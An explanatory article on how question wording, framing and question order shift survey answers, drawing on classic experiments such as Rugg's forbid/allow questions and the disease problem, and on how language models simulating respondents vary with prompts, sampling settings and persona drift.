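# How context, framing and question order change the answers of people and of the language models that simulate them

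## What counts as inconsistency and how it is measured

People's survey answers depend partly on how a question is worded and which questions came before it. Survey methodologists have studied this since at least the 1940s, because opinion polls and much of social science rely on such answers. In the 2020s, researchers also began asking large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, to answer survey questions as a particular person or kind of person would. The models' answers also change when the text around a question changes.

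In April 2019 the Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI), a US polling organisation, accidentally asked the same 1,100 adults twice whether they favoured allowing a small business owner to refuse products or services to gay or lesbian people on religious grounds. The question appeared first in a block about LGBTQ rights, and later in the call in a block about refusing service to African Americans, Jews, Muslims and other groups. Greenberg, Huff and colleagues (2021) report in *Using Randomization to Learn About Framing Effects on LGBTQ Rights Questions* that 38% were in favour the first time and 30% the second. The two answers did not match for 29% of respondents.

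Suppose one of those respondents, a woman, says "favour" in the first block and "no" in the second. A researcher gives a language model her age, state, party and religion, has it answer both blocks as she would, and gets the same two answers. Judged by the answers alone, the simulation is a success, but she and the model may have switched for different reasons. She may have switched because the other groups made her think of discrimination, or because she was unsure all along and could have gone either way both times. The model may have switched because the second block offered yes and no instead of a four-point scale, or because of a random draw.

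Does she have a true answer that is independent of any questionnaire? And does the model's change of answer reproduce hers, or does it come from something in the model that has no counterpart in her?

### Names for the effects

Self-inconsistency means that one respondent, human or simulated, gives different answers to what is meant to be the same question, whatever the cause.

A wording effect is a change in answers caused by phrasing the question differently. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that in 2005, 51% of Americans favoured letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", but 44% did when the question used the phrase "committing suicide". A framing effect is a wording effect in which the facts stay the same and only their description changes, as when a doctor presents the same treatment results as lives saved or as lives lost. If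 the facts change too, different answers needn't be inconsistent. In January 2003, 68% of respondents favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Someone could consistently say yes to the first question and no to the second, because the risk of thousands of casualties can be a reason to oppose a war.

A context effect is a change in answers caused by anything around the question, such as earlier questions or the survey's stated purpose. It is called a question-order effect when the cause is the order of the same questions. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes an experiment in which 34% of people said that driving standards in general had fallen, compared with 27% of those who had just answered a question about younger drivers. This is a contrast effect, in which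 the answer moves away from what the earlier question brought to mind. In assimilation, the answer moves towards it. The drop in the PRRI survey looks like assimilation. When the item about gay and lesbian people opened the second block, 40% said yes to refusals, compared with 24% to 31% when a different group came first.

Greenberg and colleagues call their result a framing effect, and many researchers use the term that broadly. For example, *Improving the accuracy of self-reported height and weight in surveys* treats wording effects and context effects as two subtypes of framing. They are worth separating because an experimenter can vary one without the other. *Attitudes towards assisted dying are influenced by question wording and order* varied them separately and found both effects, with no significant interaction between them.

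In a real change of mind, the opinion itself has changed, so the person would also give the new answer on the old questionnaire. Random error covers mishearing, slips and the nearly random answers of people who are torn, or who have no opinion but answer anyway (non-attitudes). It affects two large groups about equally, so it mostly cancels out when a researcher compares their totals, but not when the researcher counts the individuals who switched.

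With enough related items, a statistician can estimate these sources separately, but a single opinion question provides much less information for doing so. *Quantifying Effects of Item Wording and Multiple Sources of Measurement Error* used a ten-item self-report scale that college students filled in twice, a week apart. Positive and negative item wording accounted for 8.6% of the variance in scores, respondents' temporary states for 4.4% and random responding for 3.2%.

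### Three designs

Most of what researchers know about these effects comes from split-ballot experiments, in which they randomly divide the sample in half and give each half a different version of the questionnaire. Because the split is random, Pew Research Center treats the two halves as essentially identical and attributes significant differences in their answers to the versions. The experiment tests only consistency, so it can show that answers depend on the form of the question but usually not which form is better. Kalton and Schuman point out that a question about hourly pay has a true value that researchers could in principle find in another source, but an opinion question has no true value.

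The experimenter also doesn't learn who would have answered differently. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, illustrate this with an example about online privacy. Suppose 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. Each customer faces only one of the two policies. If the default pulls everyone it affects in the same direction, which Goldin and Reck call frame monotonicity, the share of customers in each group can be calculated from these totals: 40% agree under both policies, 35% refuse under both, and 25% go along with the default.

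Without that assumption, the same two percentages fit any share of switchers from 25% to 95%. Let *d* be the share of contrarians, who agree only when refusing is the default. For the totals to stay the same, 25% + *d* must go along with the default, so the share of switchers is 25% + 2*d*. The totals allow any *d* from 0% to 35%.

Had PRRI given its two blocks to separate halves of the sample, its 38% and 30% would have fitted anything from 8% to 68%. Because the same people answered both, Greenberg and colleagues could count. This is the within-person repeat with a changed context. Some 21% of respondents favoured refusals both times, so roughly 17% left the favouring side between the blocks and 9% joined it, which nets out to the 8 points in the totals. (The few points still missing from the 29% are presumably people who gave no opinion on one of the two occasions.)

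The count doesn't explain why people switched. Some of them would have switched even on hearing the identical block again, and PRRI never repeated a block unchanged. The answer options also differed. Greenberg and colleagues think this mattered little, and the totals support them. When the item opened its block, 42% were in favour on the four-point scale and 40% on the yes/no version. Their best evidence for a context effect is the direction of the switches. PRRI shuffled the questions within each block. When the item came later in the second block, the odds of moving from opposition to support were 0.2 to 0.5 times the odds when it came first, though the difference was not statistically significant for one of the five later positions.

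People can also remember their first answers and may repeat them to seem consistent, which would hide a context effect. The first block of questions may also have prompted them to think about the issue.

In an unchanged retest, the same person answers the same questionnaire again after a gap. Retest agreement is how often the two answers match. Mismatches come from random error or from a real change of mind. The mix depends on the length of the gap, since people remember their answers after an hour and may hold new opinions after a year. Retest agreement does not detect a stable context effect. If questions about Jews and Muslims move the woman to "no" on both occasions, her answers match even though the context changed them.

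| Design | What the researcher compares | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split ballot | Random halves of a sample, each with its own version | The net shift in the group | Flips that cancel out; which individuals would have changed |
| Within-person repeat, changed context | One person's answers to two versions | Individual flips, in both directions | Whether a flip came from the context, from random error or from having answered before |
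| Unchanged retest | One person's answers to the same version, twice | Random error and real change, mixed together | Context effects, because the context is the same both times |

The within-person repeat therefore needs an unchanged retest beside it. Only switching beyond what happens with nothing changed is evidence of a context effect.

### How a language model answers a survey

*Heads or Tails (2025)* defines a language model as a probability distribution and a way of drawing from it. The model receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A sampling function then uses a random number to pick one, the chosen token is added to the text, and the process repeats.

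To make a language model answer as a survey respondent, a researcher writes a persona prompt that specifies whom to imitate. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues note in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) that this prompt can be anything from a single demographic attribute to the transcript of a two-hour interview. They add that without any information about the person, the model's answers lean towards the views of younger, better-educated and more liberal people. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a plain statement of demographic facts followed by the survey question.

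If the model, given the woman's description and the question, assigns a probability of 0.7 to "favour" and 0.3 to "oppose", the researcher can treat these probabilities as the answer. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas (2026)* does this for every persona and averages the results into an estimate for a country. However, *Survey Response Generation (2025)* notes that the first-token probabilities may not match the answer the model goes on to write, because a written answer can start with something like "My answer is".

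The researcher can instead let the model draw an answer. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw, by raising each to the power of one over the temperature and rescaling them to sum to one. At temperature 1 the probabilities stay the same, and about 70 of 100 runs give "favour". At 0.7, which *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* describes as the usual choice in survey simulations, the 70 to 30 split becomes about 77 to 23. At zero the model always gives the most probable answer. The researcher can also have the model write out a percentage for each answer, which *QSTN (2025)* lists as a "verbalized distribution". So one model with one persona can yield a single answer or a distribution, depending on how the researcher collects it.

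How much a model's answers vary depends heavily on its training. A base model, which has learned only to continue text, stays close to the variety of human writing. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation (2026)*, base models scored 0.95 to 0.97, near the ceiling, on a measure of how closely their output matches the distribution of human-written text. Instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests and answer as an assistant, tends to concentrate the probability on one option.

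Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It answered A in all 200 runs. When they had it describe the distribution, it wrote 70% and 30%. For some of their targets the leading option was about a million times as probable as the runner-up, and spreading the answers out again would have taken a temperature near 17, where OpenAI's interface stops at 2. They also compared three smaller base models with their instruction-tuned versions, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match with the target distribution. The base models averaged about 0.2 and the tuned ones 0.34 to 0.54. (The base models were not reliable either, and every one of them failed on both uneven five-option targets.)

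This made the collection method important for opinion questions. GPT-4o's error against real Pew results was 0.22 when it stated percentages and 0.46 when its persona answers were pooled. The choice may matter less on current models. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth? (2026)* expresses a simulator's accuracy as the number of human respondents it is worth. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 23.2 respondents when it estimated the percentages directly and 22.0 when sixteen simulated personas answered as individuals. For GPT-6.1-sol, the figures were 20.3 and 16.0.

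### The same designs on a simulator

All three designs carry over to simulated respondents, and one thing becomes easier. A researcher can copy a persona and give each copy a different questionnaire, with no memory of the other's answers. Kutzner and colleagues, some of whom work for a company that sells synthetic respondents, point out that no human study can do this. Prompt sensitivity is a change in the answers caused by a change in the text. Running the identical prompt again corresponds to the unchanged retest and gives the run-to-run agreement. Kutzner and colleagues want that baseline reported next to any comparison between versions, because two copies in the same condition can also disagree. But run-to-run agreement depends partly on the model's settings. At temperature zero it is close to perfect for any persona, even one modelled on a person whose opinions change from day to day.

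Simulated respondents also pose a problem that human respondents don't. A persona prompt leaves most of the person unspecified, and the model fills in the missing details from the rest of the text, including the survey question. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, call the result user drift. In their example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to one of two health coaches. He may become a serious athlete if the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, or someone less active if the coach keeps to generalities.

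To test for drift in a survey setting, they specified only age and sex and put one of two leading statements before a political question. In separate branches of the conversation, they asked the simulated respondents for their race, citizenship, party and political ideology. A leading statement cannot change a real person's race or citizenship, but for most of the models they tested, the answers to these background questions differed between the two statements. So when the simulated woman says "favour" in one questionnaire and "no" in the other, the model may have simulated two different women.

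Longer descriptions of the respondent reduce drift, but unevenly. Lin and colleagues found that adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased the drift in several models. The drift fell once the prompt also included the respondent's religious habits and answers to questions close to the survey's topic.

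## How wording and framing change people's answers

In 1941 the polling researcher Donald Rugg published a comparison of two questions about free speech. One asked, in the wording that Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* reproduces, "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" The other had "forbid" in place of "allow". If not allowing something is the same as forbidding it, the share who say no to the first question should equal the share who say yes to the second. As *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* recounts, 75% would not allow the speeches, but only 54% would forbid them. (Those percentages leave out people who gave no opinion. With them included, the figures are 62% and 46%.)

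Each respondent heard only one version, but as in Goldin and Reck's privacy example, the gap between the totals sets a minimum for how many would have contradicted themselves if asked both questions. The 21-point gap is the share who would say no to both minus the share who would say yes to both, so at least 21% of the people with an opinion would neither allow the speeches nor forbid them.

The effect has held up well. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who ran many of the classic American wording experiments, found it again in the 1970s. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, tested it and 12 other psychological effects on 36 samples totaling 6,344 people. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, count 36 successful replications in that study, across ten countries and seven languages.

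Researchers agree less about why it happens. Rugg thought that "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more obvious. Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, traced the gap to indifferent people. Someone who doesn't care about the speeches doesn't want to ban them or give them permission, and so answers no to both questions. Four experiments with 1,008 German adults supported this. Holleman (2006), in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, ran ten more and concluded that the two questions measure the same attitude, which people then translate into different answers. Holleman found that part of the gap arises because "yes, forbid" and "yes, allow" both sound extreme to someone with moderate views, and that answers to "allow" questions have vaguer meanings than answers to "forbid" questions.

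Reuband, in *Variationen der Permissivität* (2003), repeated Rugg's experiment in a local survey in Germany and attributed most of the difference to the questions not stating the alternative. Many people apparently did not want certain behaviour tolerated but were reluctant to have the law ban it. That opinion is coherent, but neither of Rugg's questions lets people express it. Some of the 21% may have held it.

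The choice between "forbid" and "allow" can also affect how people respond to arguments they read afterwards. In the three experiments of *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, a total of 655 people considered either forbidding or allowing something (genetically modified organisms, euthanasia, or barbecues in public places) and then read arguments on both sides. Those who had considered forbidding it moved further from their initial attitude than those who had considered allowing it. Holleman's account of answers as translations doesn't cover this result, because the attitude itself shifted.

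### Wordings that add a reason

The General Social Survey, a long-running national survey in the United States, asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems. Since the 1980s it has asked one random part of its sample about "welfare" and another about "assistance to the poor". Rasinski's *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending* (1989) reports that in the mid-1980s, between a fifth and a quarter of those asked about welfare said the country spent too little on it, compared with nearly two thirds of those asked about assistance to the poor.

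That gap of around 40 points is about twice the size of Rugg's, but it is much weaker evidence that people contradict themselves, because "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" are not clearly the same thing, while "forbid" and "not allow" at least seem to describe the same act. *Assessing the Programmatic Equivalence Assumption in Question Wording Experiments* (Huber and Paris, 2013) found that Americans do not associate the two spending phrases with the same set of programmes. Someone who wants less spent on cash benefits and more on homeless shelters can consistently give both answers.

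Political scientists distinguish equivalency frames, which describe the same facts in logically equivalent ways, from emphasis frames, which draw attention to different considerations. Some wordings fall in between. In 1974, Schuman and Presser asked Americans about a person who wanted to make a speech in their community against churches and religion. Half heard "should he be allowed to speak, or not?" and half "should he be allowed the freedom to speak, or not?" The decision is the same, but the second wording supplies a reason to say yes. Approval was 65.8% with the first wording and 71.7% with the second.

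Silber and colleagues repeated this experiment between 2013 and 2015 with 23,370 randomly sampled people in 11 countries. Adding "the freedom" raised approval by 2.8 points in the United States, 3.5 in Canada, 4.1 in the Netherlands and 5.8 in Taiwan, and by 4.3 and 8.0 points in two German samples. They found no significant effect in France, the United Kingdom, Iceland, Denmark, Sweden or Norway. They argue that the word raises approval only where people value freedom highly. Their evidence is a survey measure of how much people value freedom, available for eight of the countries, and whether the national anthem contains "free" or "freedom". The rise averaged 3.8 points in countries whose anthem contains either word and 0.2 in the others.

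This explanation is plausible, but eleven countries are few, and the anthem is a rough measure. Sweden's anthem mentions freedom, yet the word made no significant difference there, while France is counted as a country whose anthem doesn't mention it, even though its motto includes liberty. Approval was also between 79% and 94% without the extra word, which left little room for it to rise. The result does show that a word can affect answers in one country and not in another, so a wording effect depends on both the question and the population.

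### Agreeing, taking the middle and not knowing

Questionnaires often ask people to agree or disagree with a statement. To see how much this format matters, Schuman and Presser wrote two opposite statements. One was "Individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness in this ...", and the other swapped individuals and social conditions. Kalton and Schuman report that 59.6% agreed with the first and 43.2% disagreed with the second. Subtracting these figures, as with Rugg's questions, shows that the share who would agree with both statements is about 16 points larger than the share who would disagree with both, leaving aside people with no opinion. This tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content is called agreement bias, or acquiescence.

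Some studies also asked the same people both versions. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, averaged seven of them and found that 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10% disagreed with both. Disagreeing with both can be consistent, since someone who thinks individuals and social conditions are equally to blame can reject the claim that either is more to blame. But the 22% who agreed with both contradicted themselves, and up to a third of respondents gave a pair of answers that did not match. The 12-point difference between the two groups is close to the 10-point gap in comparisons of totals. Across ten studies, an average of 52% agreed with a statement and 42% disagreed with its opposite.

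Some of this agreement has nothing to do with the topic. Krosnick describes experiments in which people heard no question and had to guess which answers the experimenter was imagining. They guessed "agree" much more often than "disagree". People also answer true/false questions of fact correctly more often when the correct answer is "true".

People's answers also depend on which options they are offered. When Schuman and Presser showed people a card listing five things they might most want from a job, 59.1% chose important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment, and 17.2% chose chances for advancement. When others answered the same question in their own words, 21.3% gave answers that matched the first of these options and 1.8% gave answers that matched the second. Nearly 60% of the free answers fit none of the five options, although almost everyone who saw the card picked one of them.

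Offering a middle position has a similar effect. Kalton and Schuman report that it increased neutral answers by 10 to 20 percentage points in one series of experiments and by 15 to 49 in another. This would worry pollsters less if the middle position drew from both sides in proportion to their size, because the ratio between the sides would stay the same. A split of 60 to 30, for example, might become 40 to 20. This happened in the first series, but not in two of the three experiments in the second series that used a three-point scale, so pollsters can't count on it.

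Fewer people offer views on things they have never heard of when a question includes a "don't know" or "no opinion" option. Schuman and Presser asked about proposed laws so obscure that few respondents, if any, could have known of them. About 30% gave an opinion anyway, but 10% or fewer did when the question offered "no opinion" as an answer. A stronger version, the full filter, first asks people whether they have an opinion on the subject. In Schuman and Presser's experiments, the full filter typically raised the share of "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 percentage points. But among those who still gave an opinion, the balance between the two sides usually stayed much the same.

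Krosnick's review gives reasons to doubt that a "no opinion" option filters out non-attitudes and leaves the real opinions. Offering the option doesn't make the remaining answers more reliable, and the people who choose it, when pressed by interviewers, express views that predict other things about them. Some choose it because they are torn or think they don't know enough to be entitled to an opinion. Others want to avoid the effort of working one out.

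A recent experiment shows the same mixture of change and stability. *What We Learned From a Survey Experiment About Global 'Superpowers'* (Silver, 2026) describes how Silver and two colleagues at Pew Research Center developed a question about world powers. In interviews with 12 Americans, they first asked whether the world was unipolar, bipolar or multipolar. Some people found the terms confusing, and a couple thought "superpower" meant a supernatural ability. The researchers settled on asking "what country or countries are global superpowers" and added a definition of a superpower as a country that is both militarily and economically dominant.

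In March 2026, people on Pew's national panel were asked to name the world's superpowers in one of two ways. One group was asked directly and could name up to six countries, say there were none, or say they didn't know. The other group first had to say whether any country was a superpower, and only those who said yes then named them. In this second group, 23% were unsure at the first step and another 5% at the next, more than in the group without the filter. The shares naming each country differed significantly between the two forms, but in both, people named the United States most often, then China, then Russia.

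Survey researchers often assume that wording may change the percentages but not the comparisons between groups, an assumption Schuman and Presser called "form-resistant correlation". It held up well in the freedom experiment, where the correlation between the countries' approval rates under the two wordings was 0.90. It failed in the experiment about jobs, where men were more likely than women to value pay and advancement when they chose from the card, but not when they answered in their own words.

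### Lives saved and lives lost

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known equivalency frame in 1981. Participants imagine that the United States is preparing for a disease that will probably kill 600 people, and they choose between two programmes. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* gives the full wording. In the gain frame, "200 people will be saved" under Program A, while Program B has a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. In the loss frame, "400 people will die" under Program C, while Program D has a one-third probability that nobody will die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 will.

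A and C are meant to be the same programme, and so are B and D. The gamble saves 200 people on average (a third of 600), the same number as the certain option. Yet people were more willing to gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths. Only 22% chose the certain option then, compared with 72% when the outcomes were described as lives saved.

Gain-loss framing was also among the 13 effects Klein and colleagues tested, and it was one of the ten that replicated consistently. *Online panels in social science research* compared people from MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, with participants from Prime Panels, another online source, and found no significant difference in the size of the effect. About 25% of the MTurk workers had seen the problem before, but this made no difference either. *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences*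 reports that researchers put the problem to participants in 42 countries during the Covid-19 pandemic.

| Sample | Chose the certain option, lives saved | Chose the certain option, lives lost | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, 1981 | 72% | 22% | 50 |
| MTurk | 73.7% | 41.0% | 32.7 |
| Prime Panels, passed a screening test | 63.7% | 37.1% | 26.6 |
| Prime Panels, failed the test | 65.1% | 42.6% | 22.5 |
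| 42 countries, during the pandemic | 66.2% | 36.5% | 29.7 |

The effects found in later studies are smaller than the original one, but still large. They also vary by country. In Australia, 68% of participants chose the certain option in the gain frame and 27% in the loss frame, compared with 54% and 35% in the Czech Republic.

By the same reasoning, at least 30% of the participants in the 42 countries would have chosen differently if they had received the other version. That minimum applies to people who see only one version, because someone who sees both may notice that the two are equivalent and correct the second answer. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984) that the effect persists when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes. People were typically puzzled when shown their conflicting choices. After rereading the problems, they still wanted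 the safe option when outcomes were described as lives saved and the gamble when they were described as lives lost, but they also wanted to be consistent.

### When a shift is an error

According to rational choice theory, people's choices should not change when the same events are described differently. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* calls this principle, known as description invariance, one of the theory's least controversial, which is why researchers usually take a framing effect as evidence of irrationality.

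In some cases, it is easy to prove that people's answers are wrong. Kalton and Schuman describe an experiment that asked about family income through a series of yes/no questions. One version started by asking whether the income was more than $5,000 and worked upwards, and another started at $25,000 and worked down. In the first, 37.5% of respondents reported at least $15,000, and in the second 63.7% did. The starting figure doesn't affect a family's income, so many of these answers must have been wrong.

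Answers about opinions and choices can't be checked against a record such as a bank statement. In *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (2006), Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue that some framing effects are not errors. They point out that a listener learns both what a description says and that the speaker chose to put it that way. If speakers tend to use different wordings in different situations, their choice of wording is evidence about the situation.

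Suppose that half of all new treatments are better than the usual one. Doctors describe 80% of the better treatments by how many patients survive, but only 50% of the others, and describe the rest by how many die. A patient who hears "90% survive" can then work backwards. Out of 100 treatments, 40 are better ones described by survival and 25 are others described by survival, so the probability that this one is better is 40 out of 65, or about 62%. For a patient who hears "10% die", it is 10 out of 35, or about 29%. The two sentences are logically equivalent, but they should leave the two patients with different beliefs, and the first has better reason to accept the treatment. (The numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever the doctors' choice of words depends on how good the treatment is.)

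A speaker's choice of words seems to reflect background information, which listeners then infer. McKenzie and Nelson found, in *What a speaker's choice of frame reveals* (2003), that people were more likely to describe a cup with water at the halfway mark as half empty if it had started out full, and that listeners who heard "half empty" tended to infer that it had. Krosnick's review describes similar inferences in surveys. Respondents give more weight to information that comes late in a question because they assume the researcher put the important part last. Some also read a scale from −5 to +5 differently from a scale from 0 to 10 because they suppose the researcher chose the numbers for a reason.

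People in a split-ballot experiment are wrong if they assume that the wording of their question is deliberate, because chance decides who gets which wording. But they don't know this, and in ordinary conversation it is sensible to assume that a stranger's wording is deliberate.

The argument fits best where a frame describes a single thing by one of two complementary numbers, such as survival and death rates. It may also help explain the answers to Rugg's questions. "Should the United States forbid these speeches?" suggests that the speeches are legal now, while "should it allow them?" suggests that they are not. A person who says no to both may want the law left as it is, but each question implies a different current law. Reuband raises, but does not settle, the similar possibility that each question implies a normal state of affairs from which the respondent may depart.

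The disease problem is harder to settle. Its certain option, "200 people will be saved", doesn't say what happens to the other 400. In *Do framing effects reveal irrational choice?* (2014), David Mandel found that most people read the number as "at least 200". On that reading, the certain option is better in the gain frame, where at least 200 people are saved, than in the loss frame, where at least 400 die. When Mandel made it explicit that the numbers were exact, the framing effect vanished. But in *"Exactly": The Most Famous Framing Effect Is Robust To Precise Wording* (2013), Simmons and Nelson reported that the effect persisted when they added the word "exactly". So it remains unclear how much of the effect comes from the way people read the numbers. The puzzled participants whom Kahneman and Tversky describe could learn little from the choice of frame, because they had both versions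 in front of them and could see that they matched.

Information leakage does not explain agreement bias, or at least not most of it. A respondent might take a statement as a hint of what the researcher believes and go along with it. That could explain why people agree with one statement about crime, but hardly why they also agree with its reversal. It also does not explain why people guessed "agree" when there was no statement.

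### Whether strong opinions protect

Agreement bias seems to depend more on how much effort a person can or will put into a question than on how much they care about the subject. Krosnick reports that it is no more common among people who find the topic less important, have weaker feelings about it or are less confident of their view. It is more common among people with more limited cognitive skills, among tired respondents, on difficult questions and in telephone interviews. Similarly, the extra word in the freedom experiment had less effect on highly educated respondents. Silber and colleagues suggest that these people had thought of free speech without the reminder.

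The strength of people's attitudes matters more when a questionnaire lets them avoid taking sides. People who consider an issue unimportant are more likely to choose "no opinion" when it is offered. In *Attitude intensity, importance, and certainty and susceptibility to response effects* (1988), Krosnick and Schuman found that people with weak feelings were also more likely than people with strong ones to choose a middle option.

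Hippler and Schwarz's explanation predicts that the choice between "forbid" and "allow" will affect people with a definite view less, because indifferent people are the ones who say no to both. But someone who is indifferent about whether a particular speech goes ahead can still care a great deal about free speech. They can hold a moderate position on that case and be unwilling either to forbid the speech or to allow it.

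## How earlier questions change people's later answers

In 1948, American pollsters asked whether the United States should let in Communist reporters to report for their home countries. Of the people who heard this question first, 37% said yes. Among those who were first asked whether a Communist country like Russia should admit American reporters, 73% said yes to the Communist reporters. Both groups heard the question in the same words, yet the 36-point gap is larger than the 21-point gap between Rugg's two questions about speeches.

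*Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) follows the survey researchers Schuman and Ludwig in attributing such jumps to a norm of even-handedness. Most Americans in 1948 wanted Russia to admit American reporters. Someone who had just said so would find it hard to refuse Communist reporters the same access, but someone asked only about Communist reporters might never think of the comparison. The reverse can also happen, since someone who has just opposed admitting Communist reporters is in a weak position to demand access for American ones.

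Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment around 1980, and both shifts appear in the counts that Smith gives in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*. When the question about Communist reporters came first, 57% of 174 people said yes to both questions and 33% said no to both. When the question about American reporters came first, 74% of 170 people said yes to both and 14% said no to both. About nine in ten people therefore treated the two countries alike in either order, and the order mainly influenced whether they would admit both sets of reporters or neither. The effect was smaller than in 1948, with support for admitting Communist reporters at 57% when that question came first and 76% when it came second.

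### Even-handedness in other countries

Between 2013 and 2015, Stark and colleagues tested whether such effects occur outside the United States. They ran two classic question-order experiments on 14 random samples in 12 countries, with 25,640 people in total. One came from a 1947 Gallup poll with separate questions about whether labour unions and businesses should be allowed to spend money to help elect or defeat political candidates. In that poll, 23% of Americans would allow it for unions when that question came first, but only 16% when it came second. For businesses, the share rose from 13% when the question came first to 24% when it came second.

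If even-handedness causes the effect, it should occur only where people favour one side to begin with, because people who see no difference between unions and businesses have nothing to correct. The results fit this prediction well. In the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, people were more willing to let unions spend money than businesses, and support for businesses rose by 4 to 6 points after the question about unions. In Denmark and Taiwan, where people initially favoured businesses, support for unions rose by 5 points after the question about businesses. In Norway, Sweden and two German samples, initial support for the two was about equal, and the order made no significant difference.

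Iceland was the exception. Support there started at 8.6% for businesses and 4.3% for unions, and asking about businesses first did not raise support for unions. Asking about unions first raised support for businesses to 12.9%, widening the gap when even-handedness should have narrowed it. The two-sided effect of 1947, in which the favoured side also loses support, recurred only in the United States and Canada.

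The change of direction between countries is good evidence that the second answer moves towards the first, but weaker evidence that fairness is the reason. If some people repeated their first answer without thinking about fairness, the totals would also change only where the two sides had different levels of support.

Education mattered less than earlier work suggested. Schuman and Ludwig had reasoned that better-educated people might show a smaller effect because they could think of the other side without a reminder. Narayan and Krosnick's analysis of four earlier experiments had found larger effects among less educated people. In the new data, education made a significant difference to the effect in only 2 of 44 tests, about what chance would produce, and it made no significant difference when Stark and colleagues combined the data from the different countries.

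Stark and colleagues also re-examined Klein and colleagues' replication project, which included the reporters experiment with North Korea or another country in place of the Communist countries. The effect was significant in only 36% of the samples, but highly significant when Klein and colleagues pooled them. Since 28 of the 36 samples had fewer than 150 people, many could have been too small to detect a real effect. The samples from Italy, Turkey and Malaysia showed no sign of the effect. Stark and colleagues suggest that people there may not have favoured either side to begin with, but the published results do not include the figures needed to check this.

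### Abortion, subtraction and contrast

The other experiment shifted answers in the opposite direction. In 1979, Schuman and Presser asked Americans whether a married woman who does not want any more children should be able to get a legal abortion. When this question came first, 60.7% said yes. When it followed a question about abortion when there is a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby, 48.1% said yes. The birth-defect question got 84% yes answers when it came first and 83% when it came second.

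One explanation is subtraction. People don't usually ask the same thing twice in conversation, so someone who has just answered about birth defects may take the second question to be about a woman with other reasons for not wanting a child, and set aside the reason they find most persuasive. (This applies Schwarz and Bless's inclusion/exclusion model.) Perceptual contrast is a simpler explanation. Not wanting more children may seem a weak reason after a serious birth defect, just as a moderately heavy block feels light after a very heavy one.

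Some evidence casts doubt on subtraction. When Bishop and two colleagues asked people why they favoured or opposed abortion for the married woman, nobody mentioned birth defects. If people were subtracting, question order should also affect only those who accept a birth defect as a reason for abortion, because the others have nothing to subtract. But Smith reports that asking about birth defects first lowered support for the married woman by 13.1 points among people who accepted that reason and by 12.8 points among those who rejected it. The second figure is less certain because the groups were small, with support from 10 of the 52 people asked about the married woman first and 3 of the 47 asked about birth defects first.

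Smith suggests a variant of subtraction that would affect everyone. A question about abortion for a woman who "does not want any more children" is vague on its own. If it follows a question about a medical circumstance such as a birth defect, people may realise that the new question involves no special circumstances, and some of those who reject abortion for birth defects may turn against abortion in this case too.

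Stark and colleagues found the abortion effect almost everywhere. Support for the married woman fell by 10.2 points in one American sample and by about 21 points in both German ones. In a second American sample, it fell by 5.5 points, which was only marginally significant. But the results did not fit subtraction or contrast well, because both theories require people to find a birth defect the better reason for an abortion. In Denmark, Norway and Sweden, people approved of abortion about equally in the two cases when each question came first, yet support for the married woman still fell by 9.9, 10.7 and 3.4 points. In Japan, people approved much more often in the birth-defect case (67% to 41%), but the order made no difference. Culture is only one possible explanation, because Japan was also the only country where all the interviews were face to face, and the Japanese question asked whether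 an abortion would be "OK".

Contrast could still explain the Scandinavian results. People may have approved in both cases and still thought a birth defect the much better reason, just as someone who must call two stones either "light" or "heavy" may call both heavy even though one weighs far more. Stark and colleagues note that a rating scale could test this. But they also found practically no relationship across samples between how much more people approved in the birth-defect case and how large the order effect was. If contrast were the cause, we would expect some relationship.

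The evidence on education is slightly less clear here than for unions and businesses. Individual samples showed no consistent pattern, but across all the samples combined the effect was a little weaker among more educated people (p = 0.05). If subtraction takes mental effort, the effect should have been stronger among them.

As in the freedom experiment, question order barely changed comparisons between countries. For each of the four questions, countries' results when the question came first correlated with their results when it came second at between 0.91 and 0.99.

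### Clinton and Gore

In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans separately whether President Bill Clinton and Vice President Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half were asked about Clinton first and half about Gore first. Clinton was rated honest and trustworthy by 50% of those asked about him first and 57% of those asked about him second, while Gore's rating fell from 68% to 60%. The gap between them was 18 points when each was asked about first and 3 points when each was asked about second, an assimilation effect in which each man's rating moved toward the other's.

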